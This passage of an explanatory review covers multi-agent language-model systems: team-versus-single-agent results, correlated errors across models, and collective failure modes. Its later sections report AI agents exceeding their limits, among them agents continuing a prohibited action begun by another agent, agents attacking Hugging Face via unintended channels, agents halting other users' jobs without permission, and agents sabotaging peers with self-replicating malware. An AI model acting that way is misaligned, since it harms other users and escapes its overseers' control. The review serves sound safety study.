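| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
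| Finding information on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |

Decentralised teams, whose members debated each other, scored slightly higher than a single agent on web searches (35%) and office tasks (66%). They did well on financial analysis but badly on planning.

Records of individual runs suggest why. A financial question divides naturally, so one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the team's third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used tokens that a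 single agent would have used for thinking.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work coordination errors caused. By this measure, errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents, 7.8-fold in decentralised teams and 4.4-fold in centralised teams, where the coordinator could catch some of them. They grew 5.1-fold in hybrid teams, which had a coordinator and some direct exchange between members. The number of failed tasks grew much less, by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. A single agent failed 53% of tasks, while independent agents failed 63%.

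Teams tended to help less, or do harm, once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task's problems. This makes sense because an agent that usually succeeds leaves a team little room to improve, while coordination still adds overhead. But the 45% line is a rough average. The formula behind it explained only 37% of the variation in results on held-out data, and the debating teams did better on office tasks than it predicts. Two of the six tasks also used just 20 problems each, too few to make a difference of a few points meaningful.

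The budgets were also small, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, and a few messages use up much of that. The same messages would hardly matter in a project that uses millions of tokens, so the losses may partly reflect the teams' small budgets.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Tran and Kiela (2026) give a theoretical argument for single agents in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. It rests on the data processing inequality, a result in information theory, which implies that a message an agent writes from a set of documents can't contain more information about the answer than the documents do. An agent that sees all the documents and uses them perfectly must therefore do at least as well as one that sees only its teammates' messages.

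Real models overlook facts in long or cluttered text, so a team that sorts the material first might do better. Tran and Kiela allow for this, and predict that teams should catch up as a single agent gets worse at using its material.

One study tested single agents and teams on questions that require linking several facts, giving each team the same number of thinking tokens as one agent. The single agent was the best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, where neither arrangement could do any useful reasoning.

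In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) equalised the effort put into writing prompts. Designers of a complicated team often refine its prompts, then compare it with a single agent given a one-line prompt. Leins and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the prompts for every arrangement, with the same limits on each. They compared single answers with three alternatives: revising an answer, choosing the best of three, and a debate between two agents in front of a judge. Across five models, the largest average gain on any of the three subjects was 4.6 percentage points over a single agent with an improved prompt. The alternatives used about two to four times as many tokens as a plain single answer. The gains weren't reliably larger on harder problems and varied a lot from model to model.

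In one example, a better prompt alone raised a single agent's accuracy on programming problems from 20% to 82%. Some of the reported advantage of teams may well come from careful prompts.

Other results from 2026 favour teams even after allowing for cost. *SwarmBench* (2026) let a single agent keep revising its work until it had spent as much as a team. This improved its results on most of the four tasks, but the researchers concluded that extra spending didn't explain all of the team's benefit.

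*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) examined agents that answer questions from data. The model GPT-5.5 gained the most from working in a team, which made 4 to 16 times as many model calls per task as a single agent. Working alone, it often answered without looking anything up. When the researchers rejected answers given before any action, it did a quick lookup and stopped. On one set of questions, only 5% of these single-agent runs used the web, compared with 98% of the team's runs. The team structure evidently made the model investigate properly. It is less clear that a team is necessary, because the single agent spent at most 62% as much as the team and had no detailed research plan.

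At equal budgets, a single agent did better on Tran and Kiela's questions, but teams did better on Kim and colleagues' financial tasks. The most likely reason is that the questions require following a chain of linked facts in one line of reasoning, while a financial report draws on several sources that agents can read separately.

### Many capable agents at once

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes much larger teams. In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own computer, and all had the same instructions and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings before a separate agent made the final decision. A team running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents running the same model, each assigned to a section of code,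 found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

The team found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents. However, the independent agents had been told to look in the core code, and roughly half of the team's finds were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token, so the team's advantage came largely from choosing where to search. Its members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both would have found more than either alone.

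A coordinated team running the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws. Coordination seems to help far more with a stronger model, although some of the gap must come from each model's own ability to find flaws.

Building a program is less forgiving than searching for flaws, where an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the others' searches. When Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents write a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, all the games were bad. Agents running on two older models kept proposing conflicting changes, most of which never got into the finished program. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by working in separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

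Groups of agents can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents had favored the worse option, while the facts showing that the other was better were divided among them. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. The agents could have shared the missing evidence in one message, but as in an information cascade, an apparent consensus kept it from affecting the decision.

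In one study, larger groups of AI agents produced barely more distinct ideas than smaller ones, although generating ideas ought to suit a team better because nobody has to agree. For *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss research topics and write more than 10,000 proposals in all. They measured variety with a score that estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains. The score per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, so the estimated total rose only from 3.1 distinct ideas to 3.3.

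Variety also depended on how the groups were organised. Groups of agents playing junior researchers on an equal footing scored 8.1 for variety, while teams of experts from different fields scored only 4.7. Groups with a senior leader also produced a narrow range, but seniority alone doesn't explain this. When agents talked as equals, those playing senior researchers produced more variety than those playing juniors. Chen and colleagues did rate the expert teams' proposals higher for overall quality, at 8.5 out of 10 against 7.9, so an expert team may suit someone who needs one sound proposal better than someone looking for an idea that nobody has had.

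### Mistakes that different models share

Mixing models from different companies helps a team less than one would expect, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

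Some of this agreement must come from the questions. A tempting wrong option will attract any model, as it would a person, and a mistake in the answer key makes good models look wrong together. Whatever the cause, shared errors are a problem for a team that relies on a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. The majority was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

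Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, so consulting the second and third adds very little. Averaging many answers from one model doesn't solve the problem either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that repeated answers from a small model scatter independently around a value that is often wrong, and that other models tend to be wrong in the same direction.

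Choosing a different model as a checker has a similarly small effect. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of the false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%, while cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

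*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used the internal activity of 15 models to estimate which claims each one treated as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The paper also cites a panel of nine leading models whose votes were worth about two independent votes.

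A carefully chosen mixture of models can still help a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their variety with other, equally capable groups. The varied groups' majority votes were wrong less often on all ten tests and right more often on nine, by up to 2.6 percentage points.

A method that selects one of its members' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, also can't be right when every member is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2%, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote among them could therefore exceed 94.8% accuracy. That 5.2% was only 17 problems, and faulty answer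 keys could account for some of them. In practice the combinations did not get near the limit, because nothing in a question reliably indicated which model would get it right.

The limit doesn't apply to a team that builds an answer out of parts. No single agent in the Towers of Hanoi experiment produced the million-move solution, so there was no finished answer to select.

### Whether many weaker systems can equal a stronger one

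This debate still draws on a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Superintelligence* (2014). A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds, organised so well that they far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is a single mind that thinks much better than a human, as a human thinks better than a chimpanzee. Bostrom expected the collective kind to excel at problems that divide into parts, but argued that some problems might remain beyond it however many members it had, just as many mediocre novelists don't add up to a great one.

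Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to whichever of them is best at it. In their example, no agent could do the whole job alone, so one searches for company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations and a coordinator writes the report.

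Their main argument is that the most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheap specialists and the means to connect them. Agents can also exchange information much faster than people, and common standards make it easier for them to find and use one another's skills. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had argued in 2019 that very advanced abilities were more likely to come from many limited services working together than from one all-purpose agent.

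Tomašev and colleagues offer no experiment in which general ability emerged from a network, so the patchwork remains a hypothesis. They suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can, across a wide range of subjects. Kim and Gu's financial teams and the Towers of Hanoi system are narrow examples of this at best. The hypothesis also needs agents with different skills. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that agents may be copies of one model, since copies are easier to keep working towards the same goal, but copies also share the same gaps in skill.

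Both Bostrom and Tomašev's team can accept that groups do well on work that can be split into parts. They differ on how much important work can be split this way, which partly depends on who splits it. People supplied the strategy for the Towers of Hanoi. If agents have to find the strategy themselves, at least one of them needs to understand the whole problem, and that agent's ability may then limit the team's.

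The little direct evidence on teams that mix weak and strong models mostly counts against them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that, on web searches, centralised mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed debating teams gained two points, largely thanks to the stronger model. These teams were small, and the weaker models were mostly less capable versions of the stronger one rather than specialists. A fairer test would compare a large network of specialists with one stronger agent on the same budget, using problems that nobody had divided up beforehand.

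## How groups of AI agents go wrong together

AI agents that behave well alone can get stuck, copy one another or overlook a danger when they work as a group. Some of these failures closely resemble those of ants. Others depend on things ants don't have, such as assigned jobs or users with different goals.

### Loops

An agent that repeats the same steps without making progress is like an ant in a mill. Repeated steps are the most common failure in MAST, a catalogue of agent failures that researchers at Berkeley published in 2025. According to *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the catalogue, repeated steps made up 15.7% of failures. Another 12.4% involved agents that didn't recognise when a task was finished, and 2.2% involved conversations that restarted for no good reason.

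Repetition doesn't necessarily mean an agent is stuck. When the researchers applied the catalogue to newer models, Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Human programmers also rerun the same test after each change. Studies that look only at failures can't separate harmful habits from harmless ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has this limitation because it examines only group discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

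Some agent programs could in principle loop forever. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them, less than 1% of the projects. In one project, the program calls the model again whenever the model's output includes a web search request, and adds each exchange to the model's next input. The input grows with every lap, like the scent in an ant mill, but its known effect is to make each lap slower and more expensive.

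The remedy is to limit how many times a loop can repeat. Popular toolkits for building agents already offer such a limit, but developers sometimes leave it out or put it where it doesn't cover the loop. Hou and colleagues counted programs that could run without limit, whether or not they had ever done so. Their method also can't detect an agent that loops because of its own poor reasoning, so the true rate of loops is unknown.

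Two agents can also keep each other running by exchanging messages. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes several attempts to draw agents into endless work. In one, two agents began a confused conversation, but one of them, Flux, resolved the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes. The researchers then prompted Flux and another agent, Ash, to relay each other's messages. That exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or roughly 280 an hour, before the owner intervened.

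The instruction to relay messages probably caused the loop, because each message then gave the other agent a reason to send one. The beetles in cyclic pursuit are similar because each one's movement gives the next something to chase. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that the repeated steps in MAST's catalogue don't arise among agents with separate contexts (the text each model has in front of it). The loop between Ash and Flux suggests that such agents can still get stuck repeating themselves through their messages.

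### Agreement on an arbitrary choice

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 language-model agents play a naming game. The game paired agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group.

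With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also agreed. Reinforcement leads Argentine ants to settle on one of two equal branches of a bridge in a very similar way.

The reinforcement was much stronger than in the ants. In a version with two letters, agents whose first match succeeded used the same letter again 99.4% of the time, and those whose first match failed switched 97.3% of the time. In the bridge model, the second ant follows the first only 52% of the time.

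On the bridge, chance decides which branch wins, but the groups of agents favoured particular letters, even with models that had no detectable preference when they made their first choice. The bias came from how the agents responded to their history, so tests of single agents with no history would have missed it. After one pattern of two failed matches, agents chose the letter M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that pattern were swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time.

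Agreeing on a letter is harmless, so this is not a collective failure. But the groups kept their letter indefinitely unless a large enough minority always used a different one, and overturning a letter that the group favoured took a larger minority. A bad habit, such as skipping a safety test, might persist the same way. Ashery and colleagues didn't test this, and the models they used are now several generations old.

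### Plans that spread between agents

An agent that would rarely break a rule on its own may still join in after another agent starts. Wu, Ying and colleagues compare this to an epidemic in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). One agent deviates by itself, and others read its plan and adopt it. An agent recovers when it corrects itself or someone isolates or resets it.

The deviation can grow if each affected agent brings in more than one other, on average, before it recovers. In the simplest version of the model, this number is

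R₀ = dq,

where d is the number of agents that receive the plan from one affected agent before it recovers, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts it. If d is 4 and q is 40%, then R₀ is 1.6 and the plan can spread widely. If training cuts q to 20%, R₀ falls to 0.8, and an outbreak reaches an average of five agents, including the first. Faster correction also helps, because it lowers d.

A large system will probably produce a first deviation eventually, however rare deviations are. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of being a deviation, a million independent decisions have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

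This threshold is similar to the one in Mokhtari and colleagues' simulation, in which a thin trail lasts only if agents join it faster than they drift off. Recovery corresponds to agents drifting off the trail.

Wu and colleagues used 20 tasks to test how readily models take up a bad plan. On ordinary versions of the tasks, four models did harm in at most 5% of runs. The researchers then gave each model an unfinished record in which an earlier agent was about to take a prohibited action, with no instruction except to continue. The models carried out the action in 40% to 95% of runs. One DeepSeek model did so 85% of the time, compared with 40% when a user asked for the same action directly. A model's refusal of a harmful request is therefore a poor guide to whether it will finish a harmful action that another agent started.

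The proposed action at the end of the record seems to have mattered most. When one model received only part of the record, it did harm in 6 of the 22 runs where that part included a complete proposed action, and in none of the other 38. An ant likewise follows a trail without knowing why others made it. Unlike an ant trail, though, the full record also contained a reason to turn back, namely the facts that made the action forbidden.

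The experiment covers only one step of an epidemic. The harmful records came from a model with weakened safeguards, and Wu and colleagues didn't test whether an agent that adopted the plan would pass it on. They found separately that two supposedly isolated programs in a common test set-up could exchange data over a shared network. Nobody has measured d, q and the recovery rate together in a working system, so R₀ for such a system is unknown.

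An incident in 2026 suggests that agents can influence their peers outside such experiments too. During testing, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated through channels that nobody intended them to use. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue.

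It is unclear how much difference the peers made. According to Anderson, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been justifying something they would have done anyway. Anderson also cites a study that found this kind of spread is currently easy to reduce.

### Harm that nobody checks for

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each can leave it to someone else. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also explains why teams of AI agents often behave less safely than a single agent running the same model.

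In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to put first. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of those 28, which would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to $1,445 even without any unnecessary treatment.

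Either a single agent wrote a program to detect sepsis, or a manager divided the work among eight coders who couldn't message one another. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The difference was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only one with the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the safety score depended on how little misinformation the program recommended. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone or in one kind of team therefore gives little idea of how it will behave in another kind of team.

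Transcripts of the sepsis task suggest what went wrong. Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed cases. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank by 84%. On the news task, the same adjustment shrank it by only 16%, which could be due to chance.

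The researchers observed the three behaviours instead of controlling them, so the 84% figure does not prove causation. The model that read the transcripts also had each program's score, which might have biased its judgements, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation.

The researchers also changed how the teams worked. The table shows how many points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged over five models.

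| Arrangement | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. On the sepsis task, naming a lead raised the average score slightly above a single agent's, largely because teams with a lead tested the program and fixed it. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program, but it didn't increase testing. On the news task, a lead alone added almost nothing on average, but the lead and document together closed about two thirds of the gap.

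Mutual critique, even by reviewers with instructions to look for safety problems, did not reliably help, nor did telling all eight coders that each was responsible for the safety of the whole system. Apparently, a single agent had to be responsible for safety and have the authority to act on it.

The sepsis result fits the definition of a collective failure. Each coder did its assigned job, and the same model produced a safer program in a different arrangement. But the result counts as a failure only if the measure is safety, since the teams' programs did better on cost. Unlike in an ant mill, no feedback strengthened the error. The coders stayed within their assignments, which is often sensible, but no assignment covered the danger. All the models in the study came from Anthropic, so it is uncertain whether the same remedies work for other models.

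### Agents that serve different people

Srinivasan and colleagues' agents shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different user. In one of its four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each have an agent run jobs overnight on a shared budget that is too small for all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 coordinator acting for everyone completed jobs worth 64% of the best possible total. Separate agents reached 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not.

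The users' interests conflict, and some agents acted on this by stopping or cutting back other people's jobs without permission. Agents running GPT and Qwen models did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Yet runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it, so the interference doesn't explain the teams' poor results.

Idleness was a more likely cause. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents that "fail competently", by pursuing their own goals at the group's expense, from those that are simply unreliable. The idle agents were the unreliable kind, because never starting a job hurts an agent's own user as well as the group.

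Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own helped, as it did in the sepsis task. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

In another setting, personal assistants placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one user had a special request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. In at least 94% of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed the order or booking, but the message had reached that agent's context in only 47% to 67% of them. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% without that change. Like *Temnothorax* colonies that commit to a bright nest before enough scouts have found the dark one, these agents acted before the useful information reached them.

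Conflicting goals clearly matter more in an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes. Agents had to convert the same code into different programming languages. They tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware. This has little in common with an ant mill, and the remedy, as with the herders on an overgrazed common, would be to change the agents' goals or what they are allowed to do to one another.

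### Competing for a scarce resource

Agents can also overload a shared resource without attacking one another. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven small language models that repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for between one and six of them. This could represent cars choosing whether to try a charging station. An agent scored a point for trying to use the resource when it wasn't overloaded, or for holding back when it was. The agents knew how many had tried in recent rounds but not how many the resource could serve.

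Johnson compared populations of simple, identical agents with more sophisticated populations. The sophisticated populations contained different models, and their agents learned from their scores and, in one version, formed groups with agents that behaved similarly. When the shared resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, the simple population overloaded it least. When there was more room, the sophisticated populations did better and almost eliminated overload.

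The reason is how many agents act together. Suppose the agents form blocs of sizes s₁, s₂ and so on, each bloc acts as one, and each independently tries to use the resource with probability p. The variance of demand is then

p(1 − p)(s₁² + s₂² + …).

The sum in the second bracket is 7 for seven independent agents and 49 for a herd of seven. Johnson's agents usually formed two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over, which gives 19. When capacity was scarce, grouping therefore led to less overload than among learning agents that didn't group, because it kept a larger herd from forming. When capacity was plentiful, grouping made overload slightly worse.

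The comparison favours the simple agents in one respect. Johnson set each one's chance of trying to use the resource to the capacity divided by the number of agents, information the other agents never received. A designer who didn't know the capacity couldn't build such agents. Even with that information, they would still overload a resource with room for two of seven agents in 32% of rounds. Johnson also programmed the group-forming mechanism, so the result doesn't show that agents would form groups unprompted.

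"Intelligence" in the title mostly means diversity, learning and awareness of others, and the models were tiny by current standards. But Johnson reports a test of the same game with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which larger and more capable models did worse. The scoring also puts the agents' interests in conflict, because they can't all win a round. But the overload comes from many agents making the same choice at once, which can happen without conflict.

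### Copies with the same blind spot

Identical agents can make the same choice without influencing one another. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents chose between two places to get jobs done, A and B. Nine jobs were waiting, and A had room for six and B for two, so a well-spread group could complete eight. When the agents all saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose A in all 24 runs, and the group completed six jobs each time. Each agent's probability of choosing A was enough to account for the average loss, without assuming that the agents copied one another.

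This failure is easier to repair than lock-in on an ant trail. The researchers also tried giving each agent a private number and sending those with numbers below 0.22 to B. If nine agents, one for each job, each had a 22% chance of going to B and otherwise went to A, they would complete about 7.4 jobs on average without needing to know what the others were doing.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared how AI agents and people responded to the same warning about other drivers. The agents kept avoiding the less crowded road, to their own disadvantage, while the people stayed split almost evenly between the roads. More than half of the 240 people averaged under 60 minutes per journey, but none of the agents did. The people's habits varied widely, which may have kept traffic balanced, although the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

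The main weakness in the comparison with ants is that agents can reason. Unlike an ant in a mill, an agent can recognise a loop and stop, as Flux did. But it has to look at the right evidence and draw the right conclusion. If it doesn't, an identical copy that reads the same record will probably miss the same thing.

A private random number can make copies spread out, but it can't correct a false belief that they share. Correcting it takes new evidence or a checker that makes different mistakes. Anderson recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. This may help only a little, as Gorbett and colleagues found when they paired models from different families. Running the finished program on real patient data, as the safety leads did, provides evidence that doesn't depend on which model is checking.
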